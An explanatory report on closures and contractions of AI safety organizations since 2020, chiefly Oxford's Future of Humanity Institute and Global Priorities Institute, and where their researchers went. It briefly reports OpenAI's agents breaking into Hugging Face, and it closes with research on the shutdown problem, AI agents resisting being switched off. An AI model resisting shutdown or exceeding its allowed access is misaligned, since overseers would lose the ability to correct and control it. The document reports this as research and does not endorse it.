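# Closures and contractions of AI safety organizations, and what became of their researchers

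## What counts as a closure, and what can happen to the staff?

AI safety work is research, policy or support work that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Its technical branch, alignment research, is the search for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules around those systems. Support work helps both by training and recruiting people and handling grants. Since 2020, several organizations in this field have closed, dropped a research team or shrunk, and the affected staff have had to find something else to do.

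The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022, and that 600 of the 1,100 are technical. A team of ten is nearly one percent of the field. These figures are rough because the compiler made an intuitive guess for each organization after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

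### Who employs these people, and who pays

Some safety researchers work in university institutes. Two of these, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford, have closed. Others work at nonprofits, which range from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, to groups of two or three people. AI companies also have safety teams alongside the teams that build their models. The same 2025 count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, though one commenter thought Google DeepMind's team had already passed 40. Governments started later. On that count, the UK's AI Security Institute has about 75 people and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about ten. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported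 that the American center's director resigned in July 2026.

Posts end in different ways depending on the kind of employer. A university can let fixed-term contracts run out. A company can dissolve a team and move most of its members to other teams within days. A nonprofit usually has no parent body and no product to sell, so when its grants stop it has only its runway, the number of months its remaining money can cover its costs.

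Most of the grant money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and plans to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until 2026, when its managers announced its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

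The three funders differ greatly in size. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Coefficient Giving at about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million and the Long-Term Future Fund at $3 million. Coefficient Giving provides roughly 70% of the funding on the bulletin's list, though the figures involve some guesswork and double counting. A single nonprofit can depend on it even more heavily. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, Coefficient Giving would give $1 billion, but its share would fall to somewhat more than half as new donors arrive.

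A project that is not a legal entity can often still take a grant through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires this for independent researchers. A sponsored project can stop while its sponsor continues, which makes it harder to say what has closed.

### Four things that can happen to a team of ten

Imagine a team of ten researchers inside a nonprofit that employs thirty people.

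A *closure* is the end of a whole organization as an employer. All thirty people lose their posts at about the same time, the ten researchers among them, and they then compete for the same few vacancies. Nobody stays behind to look after the data or see a half-finished paper through. (A university institute counts as an organization of its own here, even though the university signs the contracts.)

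A *wind-down* is the planned end of one team or research programme inside an organization that continues. The ten lose their posts, while their twenty colleagues stay. The employer still exists, so it can give proper notice and may find other posts for a few of the ten. Suppose three move to other teams and seven leave. MIRI, for example, decided in 2024 to part with its agent foundations team, which did mathematical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals.

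A *contraction* is a loss of staff through layoffs, a hiring freeze or expiring contracts, without closure. Under a hiring freeze, four of the ten might leave over two years as their contracts end, and the organization couldn't replace them. The other six would still have jobs on a team with the same name, and the organization might never announce the change.

In a *spin-out*, a team becomes independent of its host, usually taking its staff and projects with it. All ten still have work, but they now raise their own funding instead of being on the host's payroll. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as part of FHI and later spun out, according to The Decoder.

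A *displaced researcher* is someone whose post ended because of a closure, wind-down or contraction, rather than individual performance or choice. On the invented team, the closure displaces ten researchers, the wind-down ten, the contraction four and the spin-out none. The wind-down figure includes the three who moved to other positions, because their original posts ended, although their pay continued.

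Real episodes fit these categories less neatly. MIRI's leaders considered turning their team into an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, which would have been much closer to a spin-out. AI Safety Support, which offered coaching and other help to newcomers, went on an "indefinite pause" while the Australian charity of the same name kept supporting other projects. That was a closure for the person who ran the service, though for the charity it looks more like a wind-down.

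Misclassifying the type of closure distorts the statistics. MIRI appears twice in the 2025 field count, once as a technical organization of ten people that closed in 2024 and once as an advocacy organization of five founded in 2024. Adding up the rows gives one closure and one new organization, when a single nonprofit ended a programme and changed direction.

### Five places the staff can go

The sections that follow people after they leave sort them into five destination classes:

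- the same research programme elsewhere
- other AI safety work
- related work, such as general AI development or other catastrophic risks
- unrelated work, or none
- unknown

*Exit from the field* means moving to unrelated work or to no work at all. People disagree about whether moving to general AI development should also count as an exit, and the second of three invented cases involves this question.

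The classes describe what people work on, so a mathematician who loses her post and continues the same proofs at home, living on savings, belongs under "same research programme elsewhere". "None" is for people who have stopped. Her position may well be fragile, but that doesn't change her class.

A researcher who used to study the inner workings of neural networks joins an AI company, where he spends four days a week making a chatbot better at following instructions and one day testing it for dangerous behaviour. He goes under "related work" because his main job is general AI development. Some reasonable people would object that he now works against safety. Others would say he is still doing safety work, and they have a point, because the same technique can make a product both safer and easier to sell. Goldman (2024) observes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways to stop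 language models from writing malware came from people who worked on long-term safety.

A policy analyst whose LinkedIn page still shows her old employer two years after it closed counts as "unknown". She may have left the field, since people who stay in it tend to be visible, but she may also have a government job that she does not advertise.

The last two cases can change a result considerably. If a search finds *e* exits among *n* people and fails to trace *u* of them, the true share of exits is between *e/n* and *(e + u)/n*. Suppose that of ten displaced researchers, six are still in AI safety, one is in general AI development, one has left for unrelated work and two can't be traced. The exit rate is then between 10 and 30 percent, or between 20 and 40 percent if the move to general AI development counts as an exit. The same ten people can therefore support a claim that one in ten left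 or that four in ten did, so an exit rate reported without the number of untraced people is nearly useless.

### Why the last day is a bad day to count

Looking up everyone on the staff list from an organization's final day misses people who left during a slow decline. By its own account, the Future of Humanity Institute came under a freeze on fundraising and hiring from 2020 and closed on 16 April 2024. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough mentions two people who would not be on a list from the closing day: the head of its scholars' programme, who left in August 2021, and another researcher, whose time there ended in 2023.

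The people who remain at the end are also not a fair sample of those who were there at the start. They may be the most devoted to the research, or they may just have had the longest contracts or the fewest outside offers. Counting only the staff present on the last day overstates the share who left the field if the early leavers took good jobs elsewhere in it, and understates that share if they gave up on the field. The only way to tell which is to trace the early leavers too.

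Summary data can completely hide a decline. The 2025 field count lists ten people at FHI, and its simple model keeps each organization's staff constant for as long as the organization exists. Its compiler acknowledged this when a reader asked about the early years. The model therefore shows FHI with ten people from 2005 until 2024 and then none.

Resignations are harder to classify. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman in August 2024 that the company had gone from about 30 people working on long-term safety to about 16. He attributed this to "people sort of individually giving up". Because these people chose to leave, they do not count as displaced researchers, and their departure does not meet the definition of a contraction. But the group still shrank by nearly half in a few months. It makes sense to start from a staff list that predates the trouble and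 to count resignations separately.

An official end date can also come after the actual one, or without any job losses. AI Safety Support had already been paused for a while when it made the pause official. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Despite apparently keeping their jobs, the team's members count as displaced if the Financial Times is right, but not if OpenAI is.

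### The main episodes, 2020 to 2026

The table lists causes as they were stated, and some of them explain little. A nonprofit that runs out of money may not know why funders turned it down. Arkose, which tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, applied to all the major funders in its area and got little or no feedback. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that pressed the US Congress for safety legislation, could say only that the traditional donors had not come through. For two of OpenAI's teams, The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) gives the departure of their leaders as the cause, but the departures prompted the closures without doing much to explain them. "Wind-down" is the nearest label for those teams, although it suggests a planned ending, and closures that came just after the leaders left were hardly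 planned.

| Date | Episode | Type | Stated cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Contraction, then closure | "Administrative headwinds" in its faculty | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2024 | Alignment Research Group, New York University | Closure | None given | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Wind-down | Both co-leaders left | The Next Web |
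| June 2024 | MIRI's agent foundations team | Wind-down | Leaders doubted that the work would pay off in time | MIRI |
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Wind-down | Its leader resigned | The Next Web |
| 2025 | Center for AI Policy | Closure | No money from traditional donors | Green-Lowe |
| Mid-2025 | Arkose | Closure | Lack of funding | Arkose |
| July 2025 | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Closure | None given | Global Priorities Institute |
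| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | Wind-down | None given | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams move under its research leadership | Reorganization | Closer ties between safety work and model development | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness team | Disputed | "Streamlining"; OpenAI denies disbanding it | The Next Web |
| 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund | Closure of a funder | Managers chose to step back | *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* |
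| No date given | AI Safety Support | Between closure and wind-down | Lack of funds, and burnout | AI Safety Support |

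## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shrank because the faculty that housed it stopped it from hiring. Unlike Arkose and the Center for AI Policy, which closed because they ran out of money, FHI had more money than it could spend. Many of the people who had worked there at its peak had left long before Oxford formally closed it in April 2024.

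### From three researchers to forty staff

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, such as what might cause human extinction. The computing entrepreneur James Martin paid for it, initially for three years. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so its hiring and grants went through the faculty's administration.

Much of what outsiders know about the institute's finances comes from Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed. He warns that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), is neither unbiased nor complete. According to Sandberg, the early institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Martin's school at Oxford provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Amlin, a reinsurance company,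 later added £0.9 million for work on whether the catastrophe models that insurers share could all fail together.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller and drew donors' attention. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about ten times what Martin's school had given in FHI's first seven years. It was also the largest donation the faculty had ever received, and FHI could spend it largely as it chose.

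FHI started an AI governance programme in 2017, which became its largest team, and a two-year scheme for young researchers in 2018. Just before the pandemic it had grown to around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg remembers desks in every conceivable space. Ough notes in his 2024 article that FHI was by then bigger than the faculty it belonged to, and that most of its people weren't philosophers.

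Much of the £13.3 million went unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. FHI was therefore already struggling to hire before the freeze. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of FHI's administrators jokingly named the work of reading and writing that many emails "the Oxford", as a unit of measurement.

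### How a freeze empties an institute that has money

The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. According to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book on people who work on catastrophic risks, it came late that year and shocked the staff. Yet in 2019, when they listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them, many had suggested some version of trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze.

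An organization with permanent staff can operate under a hiring freeze for years, but FHI deliberately hired its researchers on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that firing someone at Oxford is practically impossible, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates and still part with those who didn't work out. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of its hires when their first contract ended.

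A rough calculation shows how a freeze can shrink an institute with short contracts, however much money it has. If 40 people are on contracts of two and a half years, with end dates spread evenly, 16 contracts end each year. If 30 percent of those people stay on, about eleven leave, so the institute has to hire eleven people a year to stay the same size. Under a freeze that forbids hiring but allows extensions, the headcount falls to about 29 after one year, 18 after two, and 12 after two and a half, when every original contract has come up once. If the freeze also blocks extensions, nobody is left by then.

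The real FHI was less uniform than this example. Someone like Sandberg, after well over a decade there, presumably had much better odds of renewal than a person on a first contract, so the example exaggerates the loss of senior staff. The faculty also allowed occasional exceptions, which FHI had to negotiate. But the example leaves out people who resign because their colleagues are leaving, which would make the losses larger. In a personal post on the closure, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg writes that the high turnover under these contracts had kept opportunists away but was bad for careers, and that it "really bit us once we could not hire".

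The fundraising half of the freeze probably did less damage at first, because much of the 2018 grant was still unspent. But new money was hard to use even when a donor offered it. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder was willing to pay. According to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

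### Who counts as displaced?

It is hard to say how many researchers the freeze displaced, because even in good years most first contracts at FHI ended without an extension. Sandberg put the share that were extended at 30 percent.

Suppose ten people's first contracts ended in 2021 and the freeze prevented FHI from keeping any of them. In an ordinary year, FHI would have extended about three of the contracts. The freeze therefore displaced about three people, and the rest would have lost their posts anyway. Nobody can identify those three, because FHI never got to choose whom to keep.

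A strict count of the people displaced would include only the staff whose contracts the faculty declined to renew in late 2023. They were clearly displaced, but there were few of them by then, and they included veterans such as Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, who would probably have stayed as long as the institute existed. A broader count would include everyone whose contract ran out after the freeze began, even young researchers who finished a two-year scheme on schedule. Neither count includes the scholars who would have come in 2021 or 2022 but never got the chance to apply, though the freeze arguably hurt them most directly.

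Neither count is satisfactory. It would be more informative to compare everyone at FHI when the freeze began with people whose contracts had run out a few years earlier. Both groups had to find new work, but only the first did so while the institute was collapsing. The AI governance team falls outside any such count because it spun out as the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021.

### The last three years

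In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the scheme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he shared with the staff and some of the institute's allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that he delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, which had hurt the institute.

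Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but a mistake, and told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter is unusually good evidence because Cotton-Barratt wrote it while FHI was still open and hoped it would help. Most of the testimony about FHI's decline dates from after the closure, when people knew the outcome.

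By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level, though Ough doesn't give the number. Expiring contracts explain only part of the drop, because FHI's largest team had left in the 2021 spin-out and taken its jobs with it. The institute was also becoming less able to run itself. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left that June, and the faculty replaced her with an administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. The same year, FHI lost the ability to update its own website.

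Outside events then made things worse. FHI shared a building and many friends with the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In autumn 2022, the businesses of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's richest new backer, collapsed in a fraud scandal. Ough imagines that Oxford's philosophers reacted badly to this, which is plausible, but he has no testimony from them.

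In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had heard that a critic was about to release it. In the email he had written that black people are less intelligent than white people. He repudiated it and apologized, but some of his staff thought the apology was insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he went back to work.

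This affair can't explain FHI's decline, since the freeze came more than two years earlier and the institute had already shrunk back to its 2017 size. In the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter who had been consulted before the affair for a review of FHI's position at Oxford called its relationship with the university "already highly dysfunctional". Bostrom told Ough that the university said no when he asked whether the email had influenced the decision to close FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

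That answer is hard to test from outside. The faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts only a few months after the investigation ended, and a department already tired of FHI had little reason to fight for it after a scandal. The suspension also did practical harm, because for about seven months Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. His staff wanted to know where they stood, but one of them told Ough that the university would not talk to them because FHI's future was a matter for its director.

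In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Four ways out, none taken

FHI's senior staff spent much of this period looking for a way to save the institute. They first sought more autonomy within Oxford. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, asked the university's vice-chancellor to grant it. Staff told Ough that the request was poorly received, and the faculty may have resented a donor going over its head.

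They then considered appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom continued to direct its research. This was the obvious answer to Cotton-Barratt's letter. Ough reports that it never happened but not why. Appointing someone from outside would have posed at least one practical difficulty, because FHI needed an exception to the freeze to make new hires. Better management would not have lifted the freeze unless the faculty had taken it as a reason to relent.

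Two other plans would have kept FHI at Oxford but moved it out of the Faculty of Philosophy. One was to join a college, a self-governing body within the university. Ough doesn't say why this plan failed, and it may never have got beyond talk. The other, a move to the physics faculty, got as far as actual discussions. FHI staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move, but the physics faculty might have had its own reasons to hesitate over a group best known for philosophy.

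FHI's only option besides finding another host inside Oxford was to become independent, and the AI governance team showed that this could work. The rest of the staff were reluctant because they valued the connection with Oxford, and not only for its prestige. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg describes the attraction as a great intellectual milieu, a prestigious address and a place where people working on the future could meet.

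But the institute lost staff while it waited. At the rate in the worked example, an institute of 40 loses almost one person a month under a freeze, or more than a quarter of its staff over a year of negotiations. Bostrom told Ough that he now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Then he could have tried to take some 40 people with him. By the end of 2023, a new organization would have had to start with a handful of senior researchers and recruit the rest of its staff.

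### Who was to blame?

Oxford has said very little about its reasons. In a statement printed in the Oxford Times, a university spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue working on the subject. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement. The only specific reason on record comes secondhand from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

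Bostrom described what happened as "death by bureaucracy". He told The Guardian that the institute was under growing pressure to conform, as it answered to a philosophy faculty although most of its researchers were not philosophers. He complained to Ough that the faculty thought of hiring as replacing a specialist in ancient philosophy with another when the first retired forty years later, while FHI wanted to change its research as new questions came up. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to throttle the institute. Several also said that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to be interviewed.

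The former staff's agreement is some evidence, but mainly of how the freeze affected them. They were guessing about what the faculty intended, and Ough cites nothing from inside the faculty that would settle the question.

Some former FHI staff put more of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator who went on to run a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that during his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He worked there before the largest grants, so the friction predated the institute's growth. The examples Ough collected of what annoyed the university are trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill.

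Sandberg also blames the bureaucracy, writing of a "gradual suffocation" by it, but he lists FHI's own failures too. The institute put too little effort into university politics to build a lasting relationship with its faculty. Several times it seriously misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. And it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal way of working with a proper structure as it grew. These admissions are more persuasive than his complaints, because he had reason to defend an institute where he had worked for 18 years. In his personal post he compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

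The comparison fits the facts fairly well. When FHI had four people, the faculty could put up with missing forms and forgotten SIM cards. But an institute of 40 on short contracts might need to fill ten or more posts every year, and each appointment creates work for an office that exists to serve a smaller group of philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals while FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". If that is right, the faculty was doing more and more administration for work it didn't particularly value. A lack of "operational bandwidth" is then a believable reason for the 2020 freeze, even if nobody acted out of spite.

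It is a much weaker reason for the closure itself. By late 2023 FHI was a fraction of its former size and should have been far easier to administer. Within four months of closing it, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which, as Ough remarks, promised big-picture thinking about AI with entirely new staff. The university evidently had some capacity for the subject, but by then it seems to have had no wish to go on dealing with this particular institute. Only the faculty could say whether that was because of the paperwork, the scandals, the quality of the research or personal dislike.

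The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and worked on some of the same questions, outlasted FHI but closed in July 2025. Ough calls it less zany and more academically legible than FHI. Until then, its survival suggested that an institute of this kind could get along with Oxford's philosophers if it behaved more like a normal academic department, and that FHI was largely to blame for its own closure.

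## Where did the staff of the two Oxford institutes go?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said in its closing statement that its alumni would continue researching the same questions, some at Oxford and some elsewhere. Seven of its twelve best-known people have done so, or nearly so. The other five may well have too, but their present posts still need checking. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, and much less is on record about the rest of them.

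FHI's AI governance team left as a group in 2021. Other staff left one at a time over the next two years or so, and a few stayed until the university closed the institute in April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, closed fifteen months later. It had about as many researchers then as it had ever had, so its people are easier to count.

### The governance team moved as a group

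Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start its Governance of AI Program. According to Sandberg, FHI had come to think that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to develop and deploy the safe systems. In 2021 the team left the university to escape the faculty administration's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI.

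People who moved with the team changed employers but continued their research, so they belong under "same research programme elsewhere". They do not count as displaced, although the faculty's restrictions clearly pushed them out.

GovAI was still working on the same kind of question four years later. *Digital Minds in 2025*, the Digital Minds Newsletter's review of the year's work on whether AI systems could be conscious, mentions a proposal from Alan Chan and colleagues at GovAI to build infrastructure for tracing AI agents' actions to whoever is responsible and for repairing the damage.

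But GovAI's survival doesn't show where its original members are today. Someone who moved there in 2021 could have joined an AI company a year later and would now be in a different class. Dafoe founded the programme, but he too may have left. There also seems to be no published list of who moved. The nearest thing is a photograph in Sandberg's history that shows nine people at the programme's launch, including Bostrom and an operations manager.

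### People who left during the freeze

Sandberg writes that FHI lost its lead researchers and especially its junior ones because of the freeze, and that the junior researchers "have gone on to great things in the years since". He is probably right about many of them, but he is praising former colleagues and gives no numbers.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who resigned in August 2021, is a research consultant on the future of AI, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page. Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. It lists nine articles that he co-wrote between March 2025 and April 2026, several of them about tools that could help people coordinate, or notice dangers early, as AI becomes more powerful. This is AI safety work, though it differs from the programme for young researchers that he had run at FHI.

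More than three and a half years passed between his resignation and the first of those articles. For most of FHI's people, only the latest post is easy to establish, and it is little evidence of what they did just after the old one ended. By 2026, someone who was unemployed for a year can look the same as someone who started a new job the following Monday.

Tanya Singh left in June 2022 after five years in operations, and Jan Kulveit, who had led the COVID-19 forecasting project, left in 2023. Their later posts are among those that need checking. Singh's would be especially informative because operations staff can leave the field more easily than most researchers. Almost any organization can use a good operations manager, while only a limited number want an expert in AI governance.

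Two of the research scholars, whose posts would have ended after two years anyway, went on to different kinds of work. The magazine Asterisk identifies Avital Balwit as communications lead at Anthropic, after earlier work in grantmaking for AI safety and biosecurity. Communications at a company that builds AI models counts here as "related work", though some people would call it support for safety. Fin Moorhouse has done AI safety work, writing with the philosopher William MacAskill about how to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

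FHI also had a programme on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. It began in the institute's last years under the philosopher Robert Long, who now works at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, Eleos assessed the possible welfare of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus model in 2025 and organized a conference on AI consciousness in Berkeley. Long has plainly continued the same research. It is less clear whether the research was ever AI safety work, because that term usually refers to preventing harm caused by AI systems, and this research is largely about harm done to them.

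The staff who worked on biological risks pose a similar problem. Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, for example, wrote about engineered pathogens and who might misuse biotechnology. This report does not establish where they went, but counting them as losses to AI safety would make little sense even if both had joined a hospital. The 40 people at FHI's peak also included administrators and specialists in ethics. Any exit rate for AI safety should start from the smaller group who worked on AI or supported that work, but nobody has published the size of that group.

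People who left in the summer of 2022 probably had an easier time than those who left that winter. Ough describes FHI staff travelling back and forth to the Bahamas that summer, when Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to projects concerned with the long-term future. His businesses collapsed in the autumn.

### Those who stayed to the end

In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he wasn't surprised to hear it from "the IT guy", because it seemed typical of how the university was handling things. His present post also needs checking.

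Nick Bostrom was in an Alpine chalet at the time, working on a new book, and soon resumed writing. He spent part of 2024 promoting *Deep Utopia*, about a world in which the development of superintelligent AI has gone well. Ough saw no prospect of him leaving the field, and in 2025 the Economic Times interviewed him about the treatment of digital minds. Regardless of who pays him now, Bostrom therefore belongs under "same research programme elsewhere".

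Anders Sandberg joined the newly founded Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. His main project was still *Grand Futures*, a very long book on the physical limits of what advanced civilizations can achieve. He too has continued the research he started at FHI, although the book is AI safety work only in a loose sense.

Toby Ord, one of the last people at FHI, stayed at Oxford but narrowed his focus to AI. At FHI he was best known for *The Precipice*, which covers threats to humanity from asteroids to engineered pandemics. By November 2024 he was working on AI governance, a subject that FHI had helped to establish, in another part of the university, the Oxford Martin School.

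Ough also reports what two other senior researchers were doing, though not when they left. Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI had hired in 2011 to work on technical AI safety, was co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up that was trying to build fundamentally safe AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was still working on AI governance and strategy.

### Twelve people out of about forty

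| Destination class | Person | Left FHI | Later work | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same research programme elsewhere | Nick Bostrom | April 2024 | Books and papers on advanced AI and digital minds | 2024 | Ough |
| Same research programme elsewhere | Anders Sandberg | April 2024 | Mimir Center | 2024 | Ough |
| Same research programme elsewhere | Eric Drexler | Date not given | AI governance and strategy | 2024 | Ough |
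| Same research programme elsewhere | Robert Long | Date not given | Eleos AI Research | 2025 | The Digital Minds Newsletter |
| Other AI safety work | Toby Ord | April 2024 | Oxford Martin School | 2024 | Ough |
| Other AI safety work | Stuart Armstrong | Date not given | Co-founder of an AI safety start-up | 2024 | Ough |
| Other AI safety work | Owen Cotton-Barratt | August 2021 | Research consultant, writes with Forethought | 2026 | Forethought |
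| Unknown | Allan Dafoe | Date not given | To be checked | – | – |
| Unknown | Owain Evans | Date not given | To be checked | – | – |
| Unknown | Jan Kulveit | 2023 | To be checked | – | – |
| Unknown | Lewis Hammond | April 2024 | To be checked | – | – |
| Unknown | Tanya Singh | June 2022 | To be checked | – | – |

None of the twelve is classed as "related work" or "unrelated work, or none". The last five are marked "unknown" only because checking is unfinished. Evans, for example, who helped create a widely used test of whether AI models answer truthfully, could probably be classified from his own website. For now, anywhere from zero to five of the twelve (up to 42 percent) may have left the field. Several of the other entries are also two years old.

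Eleven of the twelve were probably at FHI at its peak (Long's programme began later), and six of those eleven have a known destination. That leaves about 34 of the 40 without one, including the five whose posts need checking. No exits are known, so the exit rate for the whole institute could be anything from zero to 85 percent, a range so wide that it is almost useless.

The true figure must be well below 85 percent, because FHI's largest team moved as a group into the same work. If, for illustration, ten of the 34 went to GovAI and are still in the field, the ceiling drops to 60 percent. A list of GovAI's first employees would therefore improve the estimate more than tracing another two or three well-known philosophers.

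### The closure of the Global Priorities Institute

In November 2024, Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as a comparable organization that had survived the bureaucracy of Oxford's philosophy faculty. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, using the methods of philosophy and economics, and later psychology. *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* describes the institute's first focus as longtermism, roughly the idea that the most cost-effective way to do good is to influence the very far future. AI became more prominent later. Eva Vivalt, who directed the institute after its founding director stepped down in 2022, wrote that its philosophers and economists were looking for useful ways to contribute to discussions of AI. By the time GPI closed, its researchers had written dozens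 of papers on AI risk, the economics of AI and digital minds.

The Global Priorities Institute has not stated why it closed. On its closing page, the institute gives the date, lists its publications and hopes that "a community of interested researchers" will pursue many threads of the work. Two of its former researchers, who presumably know more, help write the Digital Minds Newsletter, which reports only that the institute closed.

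GPI had 15 full-time researchers in late 2021, and its *Our team* page from its last months lists 16 researchers, along with four student scholars and two operations staff. The two counts may not treat part-time staff in the same way, but GPI clearly hadn't shrunk as FHI had, so a long hiring freeze is unlikely to explain its closure. A loss of funding, a decision by the faculty or a decision by GPI's own leaders would all be consistent with these numbers.

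There is no public evidence that Oxford's philosophy faculty wanted GPI gone. Without it, FHI's defenders can't treat GPI's closure as proof that no institute of this kind could coexist with the faculty, however well it behaved. One of GPI's activities has even continued at the university. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *UOI Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists the Parfit Memorial Lecture, a lecture series on global priorities research that GPI used to host, among the institute's highlights. Uehiro works on practical ethics and was FHI's neighbour and ally in FHI's early years.

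### GPI's AI researchers

Eight of the 16 researchers on the staff page had written at least one of the papers on AI or digital minds in GPI's final list: Elliott Thornley, Bradford Saad, Lucius Caviola, Adam Bales, Andreas Mogensen, Teruji Thomas, Eric Chen and Alexis Ghersengorin. AI was a main subject for some of them, while Chen and Ghersengorin had a single joint paper on it.

Elliott Thornley's move is the best documented. According to his profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, he is a postdoctoral associate at MIT. His main project is the shutdown problem, or how to ensure that a powerful AI agent never resists being switched off. He had already written or co-written four papers on it at GPI.

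Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, an agent that will run for one hour prefers earning five coins to earning three, but it has no preference between running for one hour and running for two, whatever it would earn in each. Thornley has proved that such an agent, if it also meets some other plausible conditions, ignores how likely each length is when it makes its choices. It acts much like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such an agent can be useful and still have no motive to give anything up to run longer. Thornley and his coauthors have trained simple agents this way and are now scaling up the experiments.

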